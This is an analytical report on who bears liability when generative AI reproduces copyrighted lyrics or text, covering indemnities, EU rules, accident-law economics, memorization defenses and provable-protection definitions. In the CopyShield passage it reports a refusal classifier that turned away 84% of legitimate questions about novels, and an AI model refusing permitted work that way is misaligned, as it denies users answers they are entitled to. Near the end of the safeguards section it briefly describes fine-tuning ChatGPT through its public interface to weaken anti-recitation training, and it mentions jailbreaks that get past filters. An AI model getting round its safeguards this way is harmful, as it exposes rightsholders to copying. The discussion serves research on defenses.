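A fine-tuner can make copying more likely in two ways. It may train the model on more protected works, which it chose and could have checked. It may also make the model more likely to return text memorized during the original training, and it usually has no list of that text. One way to separate the two companies' contributions would be to run the employee's prompt many times on both versions of the model. If the original returned the verse once in 10,000 tries and the fine-tuned version once in 100,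 the fine-tuner greatly increased the risk, even if it never had a copy of the song.

That comparison would show who raised the risk, but a company can raise the risk without infringing. Under *Cox*, an American court would hold the fine-tuner contributorily liable only if it encouraged infringement or tailored its model to infringement. The Munich rulings give little guidance because OpenAI and Suno had each trained the model they ran.

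Feng's *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs* proposes dividing responsibility under German law according to duties of care. A company in the app company's position would normally have to act once a rightsholder or a trusted third party notified it of an infringement, and would have to monitor outputs itself if its application carried a higher risk. Developers that supply other businesses or release open-source models would have no duty to look for particular infringements or to filter outputs.

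This makes sense for filters, since a developer can't operate one on someone else's computers. It is less convincing for memorization, because the app company can block a verse once it knows about it, but only the developer could have kept the model from memorizing it. The proposal also assumes that a provider does not itself generate the infringing output, which is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's view that the company running the model makes the copy.

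### Using an interface or downloading the weights

If the app sends prompts to the developer through an application programming interface (API), the developer's computers generate the jingle, which makes the developer a deployer too. It can filter outputs, keep records, suspend a customer, and correct a problem for every customer at once. A court looking for whoever technically produced the copy would have good reason to consider the developer as well as the app company.

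If the app company has downloaded the weights, it runs the model on its own computers. The developer doesn't receive the prompts and can no longer filter the outputs. It could have prevented the copy only before release, by removing duplicates from the training data or testing the model for memorized songs. The app company is now responsible for any filtering, and it might also be liable for storing the weights if a court treats them as a copy of the song.

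An app company that downloads a model usually gives up contractual protection as well. Under Apache 2.0, a common open-source license, the developer supplies the model "as is", with no warranty that it doesn't infringe. The app company would have to negotiate an indemnity separately, and a developer that gives its model away has little reason to grant one.

### Who has an indemnity

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's legal losses. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, offer one to certain business customers against claims that an output infringes. Microsoft's *For Online Services* contains a similar promise, the Customer Copyright Commitment, to defend customers against such claims. Anthropic has offered to defend commercial customers since January 2024, according to Proskauer's *Anthropic Joins the Party Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*,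 and its promise also covers claims about its training data.

Google's indemnity covers only some products. Google Cloud's (2026) list of covered products, last modified on April 22, includes generally available versions of Gemini, the image generator Imagen and the video generator Veo, but not the music model Lyria. Google Cloud's *Service Terms* also exclude pre-release products from any indemnity and generally limit Google's liability for them to $25,000 or less.

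| Company | Covered | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | API customers; ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | Individual accounts; beta features; synthetic voices made from text prompts |
| Microsoft | Commercial customers using covered products | Free and consumer products |
| Google Cloud | Customers using services on its list | Pre-release products; models not on the list |
| Anthropic | Paid, authorized commercial use | Consumer use |

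A product's name can mislead customers about whether they are covered. OpenAI's clause on outputs covers "Enterprise" customers, which it defines to include schools and healthcare organizations but not ChatGPT Business customers. Beta features are also excluded, so a company that adopts a new model during its preview may be using it without cover.

### What can void the promise

OpenAI and Microsoft set several of the same conditions. The customer loses protection if it:

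- turned off the provider's filters or other safety features;
- used an output that it knew, or should have known, was likely to infringe;
- had no right to use the material that it entered or fine-tuned the model on.

Neither company covers claims that the customer's commercial use of an output infringes a trademark.

These conditions roughly correspond to the four kinds of prompt. The hotel employee's generic request is the easiest to cover. If she had asked for the lyrics of "Roar" by name and published them, her employer should have known the result was likely to infringe. If a request supplies part of a work, the customer may not have had the right to enter it, and a jailbreak interferes with the safety features. The indemnities therefore offer the most protection to the least blameworthy users.

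OpenAI also does not cover an output that someone has modified or used in combination with other companies' products. Read literally, this exclusion would apply whenever an app company displays the output in its own app, which is what the API is for. A tribunal would probably read it more narrowly, for instance as applying only to claims that the change or combination caused. Even on that reading, the hotel employee might create a dispute by rewriting two lines of the jingle. A business customer who set generated lyrics to music, as Shane did, would have a similar problem.

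Microsoft asks more of companies that build their own products on its Azure OpenAI service. Its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires the product to include a metaprompt, a standing instruction that tells the model to avoid infringement. The customer must also test whether the product outputs other people's content, deal with any significant and continuing reproduction, and keep a report. For writing tools, the customer must switch on two filters, one that detects protected text and one that detects jailbreaks. Image generators have no additional filter requirements. The customer must prove it has met the requirements when it asks Microsoft to take over a claim.

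Microsoft's commitment protects a careful customer against copies that its filter misses. However, some products use delayed filtering, which displays text while the filter is still checking it. If the filter later flags a passage as protected, the commitment does not cover that passage, even though the user has already seen it.

### Gaps between the links

Each indemnity applies only between the companies that agreed to it. If the app company is an OpenAI customer, OpenAI's indemnity protects the app company, but the hotel chain is protected only if the app company has agreed to indemnify it. The app company can also lose its own protection because of what the hotel chain's staff do, since OpenAI's exclusions extend to the actions of a customer's end users. If a hotel employee gets around a filter, the app company could have to pay for the result.

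The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement also requires customers to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to their applications and content. If the song's owner sued both companies over the jingle, each could claim indemnity from the other. OpenAI's service terms prevail over the agreement if they conflict, which favors the app company, but the agreement doesn't address this case directly. Microsoft's terms are clearer. If the customer meets the conditions, Microsoft must defend the customer, and the customer doesn't have to defend Microsoft.

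An indemnity also leaves some losses uncovered even when the developer honors it. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI controls the defense and any settlement. If OpenAI thinks a service will probably face an infringement claim, it can try to get the necessary rights or change the service. If neither is practical, it can end the contract and refund prepaid fees. The app company would then have no damages to pay but might have to rebuild its product on another model.

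### What individual users get

Shane would have none of this protection. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* describes the version in force from June 2025 as excluding consumer use. If he had used ChatGPT through an individual account instead, he would have used the output at his sole risk under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which give no warranty of non-infringement and contain no promise to defend him.

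The same terms limit what OpenAI owes a user to the greater of $100 and the fees the user paid for the service over the previous 12 months. A user with a valid claim could therefore recover at most $100 on the free plan, or $240 if they pay $20 a month. Some places don't allow such limits, and users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms. A business that uses the individual service is worse off than Shane, because it must indemnify OpenAI for claims arising from its use.

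Companies can also try to make users responsible by forbidding infringement in their terms, though this did not help Suno in Munich. Such a ban may give a company grounds to close an account or claim against the user, but it doesn't change who made the copy.

### A $500,000 award

An indemnity does not bind the song's owner, who never agreed to it. The owner can sue the hotel chain, the app company or the developer, and recover from any that a court finds liable. A license comes from the owner, so it can prevent a claim over the works and uses it covers, whereas an indemnity only decides who pays for a claim. Simmons & Simmons report that Suno announced a licensing deal with the music company BMG within three weeks of the Munich judgment.

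Suppose the app has reproduced 20 songs, and a court awards $25,000 for each against the app company, or $500,000 in all. The app company paid the developer $60,000 in fees over the previous year. Leaving legal costs aside, the result depends on their contract:

| Indemnity | Developer bears | App company bears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applies in full | $500,000 | $0 |
| Capped at the past year's fees | $60,000 | $440,000 |
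| Void because the app company switched off a filter | $0 | $500,000 |

OpenAI's 2025 agreement limits most claims to a year's fees but exempts the output indemnity from any cap, so it does not fit the middle row. It also bars OpenAI from materially reducing that protection without the customer's written agreement. The contract wording in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* likewise exempts indemnification from the overall limit.

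In the last row, the app company might argue that the filter would have missed the songs anyway. OpenAI's exclusion refers to "relevant" features, so the company has some room to argue that a filter for something else should not count. Microsoft requires all the listed measures, apparently even if they would have made no difference. An app company could therefore lose its cover for failing to keep a test report, even if its filters were running.

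The owner is entitled to the same $500,000 in all three cases, but may not be able to collect it. If the app company can't pay and has no indemnity, the owner will recover the money only by also winning against the developer or the customers who published the songs. An indemnity is worthless to the app company if the developer is insolvent.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories to its copyright chapter commit to appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training material. They also commit to prohibiting infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warning users about them in the documentation.

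The measure applies whether the developer puts the model in its own product or supplies it to another company under a contract. A developer can't meet it by filtering only its own chatbot and leaving its API customers without safeguards. But the code doesn't specify how often a safeguard may fail. Reducing memorization before an open release is a more durable safeguard than a filter.

By August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta, whose open-weight models many other companies build on, refused to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies still have to comply with the Act.

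The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine would not compensate the song's owner. The rules also impose few duties on companies that build on a developer's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a fine-tuner generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and adapting a model to write advertisements would take far less.

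In *GEMA v Suno*, Suno argued that complying with the AI Act also satisfied copyright law, so it didn't need a license. According to Simmons & Simmons, the Munich court rejected this argument because it would leave rightsholders without recourse, and noted that following the code does not ensure compliance with copyright law. Feng similarly argues that under German tort law, the Act's rules can indicate how much care a company should take but do not set an absolute standard. A developer that kept every commitment in the code could therefore still be liable for the jingle.

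## What does each basic liability rule lead developers to do?

A company that runs a model can usually prevent accidental copies much more cheaply than its users can. The company has a reason to prevent those copies if the law makes it pay for them, but often nobody prevents them if users have to pay instead. The economics of accident law explains why, and why this changes when a user copies on purpose.

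### The economics of accidents

In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that accident law should minimize the total cost of accidents, so far as justice allows. According to FindLaw, that total includes the harm, the cost of preventing it, and the cost of insurance and administration. One way to reduce this total is to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost.

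In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Hirschoff preferred a test based on this idea to Judge Learned Hand's negligence test. Under Hand's test, a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Calabresi and Hirschoff would ask only which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the precaution with the expected harm and act on the result.

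Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Direct copyright infringement works this way. Under negligence, a party pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The economist Steven Shavell compares the two rules with a simple model in his survey of the field (Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*). If a party spends x on care, an accident that does harm h has probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The best level of care is the one that minimizes

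x + p(x)h

A strictly liable party pays for both its precautions and the harm that still occurs, so it chooses the level of precaution that minimizes the total cost. A negligence rule leads to the same choice if courts set the standard of care at that level, because meeting the standard costs less than falling short and paying for the harm.

The rules differ in how much of an activity they encourage. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of taxi drivers, who will hit some pedestrians even if they all drive carefully. Under negligence, careful drivers do not pay for those accidents, so fares are too low and people take too many taxis. Strict liability makes the drivers pay, which raises fares and leads people to take fewer taxis.

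### A service that makes 100 accidental copies a month

Suppose a developer runs its own model as a service. The model produces 10 million outputs a month, and 1 in 100,000 reproduces a protected work that the user did not ask for. If each of those 100 copies does $2,000 of harm, the total is $200,000 a month. A filter that costs $50,000 a month would stop 90% of the copies and leave $20,000 of harm. Users could instead check every output, which at $1 each would cost $10 million a month.

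These figures are invented, but they show how the developer's choice depends on the rule. The table assumes that damages equal the harm and that lawsuits cost nothing. For the knowledge rule, it also assumes that owners discover and report the works behind a fifth of the copies, and that blocking those works costs the developer almost nothing.

| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's monthly cost | Loss to others | Total |
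| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict developer liability | Installs the filter | $70,000 | $0 | $70,000 |
| Negligence | Installs the filter | $50,000 | $20,000, to owners | $70,000 |
| Liability only after knowledge | Blocks the works that owners report | About $0 | $160,000, to owners | $160,000 |
| User liability | Nothing | $0 | $200,000, to users | $200,000 |

User liability fails here because checking an output costs $1, while the expected harm from it is only 2 cents. A sensible user would check only if a copy would do more than $100,000 of harm, as it might in a national advertising campaign.

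Users would still benefit from the filter, which costs half a cent per output and removes 1.8 cents of expected liability. A developer might therefore install it to attract customers. But Shavell found that competition has this effect only if customers know how risky each seller is. A restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals if diners cannot tell which kitchens are clean. Users also have no easy way to compare how often different chatbots copy protected work.

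Shavell adds that customers who realize they do not know the risk might insist on a guarantee, which would in effect make the seller strictly liable. The indemnities that AI companies offer business customers partly serve as such a guarantee, but individual users like Shane don't get them.

Under the knowledge rule, the developer would owe at most $40,000 if it ignored every report, so a $50,000 filter would cost more than it saved. The rule also gives a developer a reason not to look for copying, because a filter that records matches can supply the knowledge that makes the company liable, as the publishers suing Anthropic tried to show before the *Cox* decision. Courts can reduce this problem by asking what a company should have known, as Chinese courts do, but that makes the rule more like negligence.

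American law may now give developers even less reason to act than the knowledge rule does. If courts decide that users make the copies, *Cox* largely protects the developer of a general-purpose chatbot from contributory liability, even after a copyright owner complains. The developer's incentives would then be close to those in the last row.

### Strict liability or negligence?

Strict liability and negligence both lead the developer to install the filter. Under negligence, however, the court has to know what the filter costs and how well it works, while under strict liability it needs to know only the harm.

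A court may also overlook some precautions. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For an AI developer, it might be how thoroughly it removed duplicates from its training data. Suppose removing more duplicates would cost $5,000 a month and prevent half of the $20,000 of harm that gets past the filter. A strictly liable developer would pay for it. Under negligence, the developer would have no financial reason to pay unless it expected a court to ask about duplicates.

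Strict liability also discourages features that do more harm than they are worth. Suppose a developer adds a lyrics mode that earns $5,000 each month but causes $20,000 of harm, even after filtering. If strictly liable, the developer would withdraw the mode or charge more for it. Under negligence, the developer could keep it running as long as the filter was good enough.

This difference is small for the service as a whole. The remaining $20,000 is a fifth of a cent per output, which would hardly change how much people use the service. The choice between the two rules matters more for products that often copy protected work even with good safeguards.

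### When users copy on purpose

Now suppose all 100 copies come from users who paste in a song's lyrics, ask the model to repeat them and publish the result. Each user could avoid the harm at no cost by not doing this. Under strict developer liability, the developer would still spend $50,000 on the filter, and honest customers would probably pay part of that. The users responsible would have no reason to stop. The filter might also block a songwriter who pasted in her own lyrics to have them proofread.

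User liability is the better rule here if users expect owners to find them and can afford to pay. Shavell's survey uses the term "judgment-proof problem" for people's inability to pay for the harm they have done. A $2,000 award deters a user who has only $500 no more than a $500 award would. In this example, user liability would have to deter at least 65% of the copying to do as well as the filter, because the 35 remaining copies would do $70,000 of harm. If most users were anonymous, the developer might be the cheapest avoider in practice even though it was not to blame.

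Many cases fall between these two examples. GEMA supplied the lyrics to Suno, but Suno's model generated the melody, so either party could have prevented the copies. Shavell notes that the idea of a single cheapest avoider depends on either party being able to prevent the accident alone. Otherwise, it can be better for both to take some care. A court could hold the developer liable except where a user deliberately sought the copy.

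### Overblocking

The law professor Oren Bracha argues in Issues' *AI and Copyright Law* that full liability would make developers block too much. A measure that prevents infringement usually also prevents some lawful uses, and a company earns only part of what those uses are worth to everyone else. *Unsettled Law* (2024) mentions Bracha's proposal for a negligence rule.

In the example of accidental copying, the filter saves a strictly liable developer $130,000 a month. Suppose it also wrongly blocks 1 in 500 outputs, or 20,000 a month, each worth $10 to users and the public but $1 to the developer. The developer loses $20,000 in revenue, so it still gains $110,000 by using the filter. Users and the public lose $200,000, which is more than the filter saves, so it does more harm than good.

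A court applying negligence could count those lost outputs against the filter and excuse the developer for not using it. This is an advantage of negligence, but the court would need reliable figures for losses that nobody normally records. Competition also limits overblocking, since users can switch to a service that refuses less often.

Large awards make overblocking worse. Shavell's result assumes that damages equal the harm, but American statutory damages can reach $30,000 per work without proof of willfulness. If the ten copies that got past the filter were of ten different works, the developer could owe $300,000 for $20,000 of harm, which would give it reason to block much more than it should.

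### New companies and open models

Goodyear argues in Issues in Science and Technology that automatic liability for developers could deter new companies and entrench wealthy ones such as OpenAI and Meta. On the same assumptions as before, a newcomer with 100,000 outputs a month would make one copy, causing $2,000 of harm. Paying for that harm would cost less than the $50,000 filter, but it would come to 2 cents per output, compared with 0.7 cents for the larger company.

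The newcomer's disadvantage is not crushing. If the award were $30,000 per work, the newcomer's cost would rise to 30 cents per output and the larger company's to 3.5 cents. The objection therefore seems to apply more to high statutory damages than to strict liability. A negligence rule would be easier on the newcomer, because a court should not require such an expensive filter for such a small risk, but the copyright owner would then bear the loss.

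Strict liability is harder to defend for open-weight models. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing from each download, cannot filter the outputs and does not know how many there will be. If it had to pay for every infringing output, it might keep the model private. A narrower rule could hold it responsible only for what it controls before release, mainly how much the model has memorized.

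### Users who cannot recognize a copy

In the other reply to Goodyear that Issues published, a management professor at New York University argues that users should remain responsible. The professor writes that Shane could have avoided infringement with basic diligence, because plagiarism software and similar tools already exist.

This point is fair for "Love Story", since even a web search might have found matching lines. It is weaker for an obscure song, or for lyrics that resemble a song without repeating its words. It also applies better to someone about to publish a recording than to someone who asks a chatbot dozens of questions a day.

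User liability also makes enforcement more expensive. The economist Joshua Gans explains that owners can pursue a few large infringers more cheaply than many small ones (Lutes (2025), in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, a collection that the US Copyright Office published without endorsing its views). If it cost $5,000 to sue a user over $2,000 of harm, the owner would usually not sue and would bear the loss in the last row of the table. Gans concludes that developer liability strengthens enforcement but raises the cost of developing AI. Which effect matters more depends partly on whether the typical infringer is a small web publisher or a marketing firm that can afford to pay.

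Lee and colleagues say that holding only users responsible would resemble how the law treats Photoshop. They think the main difficulty would be controlling services designed to infringe, which would require a separate rule.

### Safeguards that reduce memorization

Developers can remove duplicate text from their training data, which can also save them money. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text a tenth as often. These models also needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

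Other results are less impressive. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) found that deduplication only slightly reduced memorization in the Pythia models, possibly because the researchers trained them on the deduplicated data one and a half times over. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) also found a reduction, but suggested that deduplication always misses some near-duplicates.

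A developer can also change how it trains the model. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the goldfish loss. The model still processes the whole text, but training ignores its predictions for some tokens, such as one in four. If the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess those tokens, and a wrong guess usually makes the output diverge from the original.

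The method has to skip the same tokens each time a passage appears again, or the model would eventually learn the whole passage. It therefore uses the preceding tokens, 13 in the recommended setting, to decide whether to skip the next one. This works even when websites publish the same article with different headlines and advertisements.

Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a passage of 256 tokens. If a model has a 99.9% chance of producing each one correctly, it recites the whole passage with probability

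0.999^256 ≈ 77%

If training skipped a third of the tokens and the model guesses each of those correctly 95% of the time, the probability falls to about 1%. For a 16-token passage, it falls only from 98% to 75%, so the method protects long passages much better than a single line of a song.

In a test designed to cause memorization, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model 100 times on 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 of them under standard training and none with the goldfish loss. Later studies applied the method to larger models:

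- *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) trained models with 8 billion parameters and measured how closely they reproduced books, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. After 128 exposures, most passages scored above 0.95 under standard training. The goldfish version stayed below 0.4, although it skipped only 2% of tokens.
- *Democratizing AI* (2025) found that the method also greatly reduced memorization in models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Memorization still rose slightly in the largest one, probably because it had already learned the skipped tokens in earlier training.

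The second result suggests that developers should use the method from the start. The drawbacks seem modest. Hans and colleagues found no systematic drop in performance on standard benchmarks, but their models learned less from each token of text. A developer who skips one token in four would need about a third more text to train on the same number of predictions.

These tests measure only verbatim copying, so they would miss a copy that is merely recognizable.

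The goldfish loss is practical for a model that people use. According to *Apertus* (2025), the Swiss AI Initiative, a publicly funded program, used a version of it to train its two Apertus models on 15 trillion tokens. The larger model has 70 billion parameters. Both are open-weight, and output filters protect such models poorly.

### Safeguards that hide memorization

Filters and refusals are easier to add to a finished model, but they leave the memorized text in its parameters. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared three such defenses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on five public-domain novels until it had memorized much of them, and gave it the beginnings of passages to continue. Without a defense, the model reproduced 26.3% of the words that followed, counting only near-exact stretches of at least ten words.

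| Defense | How it works | Words reproduced | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive decoding | Makes words less likely if a second model trained on the novels favors them | 19.2% to 20.3% | Slightly worse answers to factual questions |
| Preference training | Trains an add-on that teaches the model to prefer a refusal to copied text | 0.2% | 58% of answers to factual questions became repetitive or incoherent |
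| Activation classifier | Examines the model's internal state and refuses before it writes anything | 2.9% | Refused 16% of factual questions that it should have answered |

How much preference training degraded answers depended on the model. In one run with a Mistral model, 10% of answers broke down, the same as without a defense. But the training also prevented less copying, which fell from 14.1% to 5.5%.

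The classifier's results give some support to Bracha's worry about overblocking. It refused 84% of requests to describe events in the novels, such as Jonathan Harker's first meeting with Dracula. People rated 48% of the undefended model's answers to such requests as possible copying, so many of the refusals were probably unnecessary. But all the questions concerned the five protected books, so a service that answers questions about everything would refuse a far smaller share of requests.

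More selective methods may reduce these drawbacks. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) describes a method that corrects the model's internal calculations only when there are strong signs of word-for-word recall. The paper reports that this suppresses memorization about as well as strong existing methods and uses 10 to 100 times less computing power than methods that retrain the model.

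Text that a model has been trained not to recite can still be recovered. Cooper describes how the researcher Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface to weaken this training, then recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles. Alshehyari and colleagues did not test their defenses against deliberate attacks like this.

The liability rule affects which safeguard a developer chooses. A developer that is liable only for infringing outputs can choose whichever safeguard prevents them most cheaply, which may be a filter. If storing a work in the model is itself infringement, as the Munich court held, a filter does not reduce that liability, so the developer has a reason to reduce memorization or buy a license.

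### Licensing deals

Music companies and AI developers have begun to make such deals. The AI music company Udio settled with Universal Music in October 2025 and with Warner Music in November. Warner also settled with Suno that month. All three settlements included plans for licensed products. Suno reached an agreement with BMG soon after the Munich judgment in 2026. According to Simmons & Simmons, GEMA launched PLAI, a service that offers licensed training datasets, a week before that judgment.

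A license lets owners charge for copying that they can't easily police. Gans compares this to academic journals after photocopiers became common. Publishers couldn't stop readers from copying articles, but they could charge libraries more for subscriptions because each subscription now served more readers. Similarly, the owner of a famous song could charge a developer more for training data if users value the model's ability to imitate the song. The owner can do this only if the developer needs permission or finds it worth paying for.

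The deals are weak evidence about rules for outputs. The American record companies sued Suno and Udio mainly over training, and the Munich court ruled against Suno on training and storage as well as outputs. A company could have decided to pay because of any of these claims.

### Why developers add safeguards

The reason developers adopt technical safeguards is just as uncertain. Hans and colleagues mention reports that companies have added measures to finished models to prevent lawsuits by data owners. But developers also adopt safeguards for other reasons, since deduplication makes training more efficient and reducing memorization protects personal information. The Apertus developers designed their models to comply with the EU AI Act's rules on data.

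Safeguards can also help a developer defend its training. The US Copyright Office treated measures against infringing outputs as a point in favor of fair use in a May 2025 report, according to Mondaq's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training*. An American developer might therefore install a filter even if users were solely responsible for outputs, because losing the fair use argument could cost it far more than infringing outputs would. The studies of safeguards measure what a safeguard can achieve, but none compares developers under different liability rules, so they don't show which rule led a company to adopt one.

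## Can a technical standard tell a blameless user from a careless developer?

A court applying a negligence rule has to decide how much care is enough, and a user who wants to avoid copying needs to know how far to trust a model. Some computer scientists have approached both problems through the idea of access from the music cases. They compare a model with a version trained without the protected work. If both are about equally likely to produce a copy, training on the work did little to cause the copying.

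### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this comparison into a definition. A model is near access-free if, for every prompt x and every output y,

p(y|x) ≤ 2^k · safe(y|x)

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the model returns y in response to x, and safe(y|x) is the probability that a clean model, trained without the work, would return it. The number k, in bits, limits the ratio of the first probability to the second, and each extra bit doubles that limit. The inequality must hold for every protected work, each with its own clean model.

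The same limit applies to the combined probability of all outputs that a court would find substantially similar to the work. Suppose a clean model would produce something substantially similar to a song's chorus with probability 2^−60, which is less than one in a quintillion. If k is 20, the real model's probability is at most 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. If k is 55, the limit is 2^−5, or about 3%, which is little protection for a service with millions of users. Short works are harder to protect because a clean model is more likely to reproduce them by chance.

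If a user pastes the chorus into the prompt and asks for it back, the clean model will repeat it, so the definition allows the real model to repeat it too. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting text into a word processor, where nobody would blame the software.

### Building such a model

Training a separate clean model for every protected work would be impractical. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any given work, at least one of the two models is then clean. To combine the models, they take the smaller of the two probabilities for each output and scale the results up so that they total 100%.

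In an example from the paper, each model has memorized one work and returns it half of the time:

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller value | After scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Work B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything else | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The combined model never copies either work. Scaling doubles the other probabilities, so k is 1.

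Repeated works can require more models. If a work appears in up to m documents, the developer may need to split the training data into m + 1 parts to be sure that one of them lacks it. A lyric that appears in 999 documents could require 1,000 models, each trained on a thousandth of the data. Putting all the copies in the same part would avoid this, but the developer would have to find them first.

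Another method keeps the ordinary model and discards any output that is more than 2^k times as likely as under one of the half-data models. Vyas and colleagues tried this on small images, with repeated copies of two pictures making up about 2% of the training data. With k set to 500, the method discarded 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 samples copied either picture. They estimated that a clean model would produce an exact copy with a probability of only about 2^−7,680, so one would remain extremely unlikely even if it were 2^500 times as probable. The estimate doesn't cover recognizable but inexact copies, which a clean model is much more likely to produce by chance.

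*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting the data by pairing an ordinary large model with a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The method blends the two models' predictions for each token, and a budget limits how far the blend may depart from the small model's predictions. The budget starts lower if the large model seems to have memorized the prompt, as with the first line of a famous novel.

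The method was tested on excerpts from 16 novels in copyright, using Llama 3.1 70B and a model with 1.8 billion parameters. At a setting that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models, 53% of the claims in generated biographies were correct, compared with 9% for the small model alone. The method made Llama about 10% slower.

However, the main version limits the average departure from the small model, so it doesn't cap the probability of each output as the original definition does. The evidence that it prevents copying therefore comes mostly from the tests, not from the mathematical guarantee. A version with a worst-case limit produced more fluent text but got fewer facts right.

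### How a near access-free model can still copy

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can meet the definition and still give users its training data word for word.

One way is through many prompts. A clean model might answer every prompt with a coin flip, 0 or 1, while the real model answers prompt number 1 with the first binary digit of its training data, prompt number 2 with the second, and so on. The real model gives the correct digit every time, only twice as often as the clean model, so k is 1. But a user who sends enough prompts recovers the whole dataset.

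A single prompt that describes a work's ideas can be enough to make a model reproduce the work. Suppose a model stores each book under a description, and always returns Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* when someone asks for advice in rhyme about facing fear and loneliness. Combining it with a clean model doesn't prevent the copying. The clean model gives the book a tiny probability, but the other model gives every other text a probability of zero, so scaling raises the book's probability to 100%. The guarantee technically still holds, but k is so large for that prompt that the guarantee provides no useful protection.

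Cohen calls a training method tainted if it lets someone who knows only a work's unprotected ideas copy its expression. Shane, who asked only for a love song, needs protection from such a method.

These models are contrived, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may work well in many natural settings. But Li, Shen and Kawaguchi's attack on an image model suggests that the weakness is real. In one test that Cohen describes, prompting with a picture's original caption produced a copy 0.40% of the time on a single try and 13.64% of the time over repeated tries. Some doubt remains because the researchers tested a modified version of the protection.

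### What makes a user blameless

Cohen's alternative starts with the user and draws on clean-room design, in which engineers receive a description of what a product does but never see the product, so that whatever they build is their own.

For a protected work c, the clean room contains a model trained in the same way as the real one, but on data without c or anything that stems from it, such as copies and adaptations. The user has the same knowledge and follows the same habits in both settings. Cohen then defines two terms:

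- A user is **β-blameless** if, in the clean room for any protected work, the chance that her finished work is substantially similar to that work, or to any other protected work that the data gives no access to, is at most β.
- A training method is **(κ, β)-clean** if every β-blameless user has a chance of at most κ of copying any protected work with the real model.

The user is responsible for keeping the risk β low, and the developer guarantees that training on protected works will not turn that small risk into a large one. The definitions apply to the finished work, after any number of prompts and edits, so under mild assumptions they rule out tainted models.

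Shane is blameless if he uses what the model gives him without revising it, because a clean model asked for a love song would almost never write the lyrics of "Love Story". Someone who half remembers the song and keeps revising until the words match could produce the same lyrics with the clean model, so he would not be blameless. This fits the ruling against George Harrison, who copied a song from his own memory.

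Oddly, the definition counts a user who asks for a song's lyrics by title as blameless, even though he wanted a copy. A clean model doesn't contain the lyrics, so he would copy nothing in the clean room. Cohen's test identifies the source of the expression, which is not always the party to blame.

### Differential privacy and duplicate works

Cohen proves that a developer can give this guarantee by training with differential privacy, a technique that limits the influence of each item in a dataset. Adding or removing one item can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Developers achieve this by adding carefully chosen randomness during training. The limit applies to the trained model, so it also applies to anything a user does with the model, however many prompts they use.

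The proof requires what Cohen calls a golden dataset, in which at most one item stems from any protected work. Such a dataset could contain the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. With ε at 5, the permitted factor is about 148 for a work that appears once. If the work appears three times, the factors multiply to more than 3 million.

If the data contains expression from N protected works, the user's risk is at most

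(e^ε · N + 1)β + Nδ

Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β of about one in a million or one in a billion. The table shows the resulting limits on risk when ε is 5 and δ is negligible.

| Protected works in the data | β of one in a million | β of one in a billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | No useful limit | 0.15% |
| 200,000 | No useful limit | 3% |

A 3% risk may be acceptable to someone writing a wedding toast, but not to a bestselling novelist who wants a risk of one in a billion. With 200,000 works, the formula would then require a β of about 3 × 10^−17, which is even stricter than the 10^−15 that Cohen gives. But the formula is pessimistic because it treats every work as a threat to every user, even though someone generating a realistic picture of a bird is not going to copy the Cat in the Hat.

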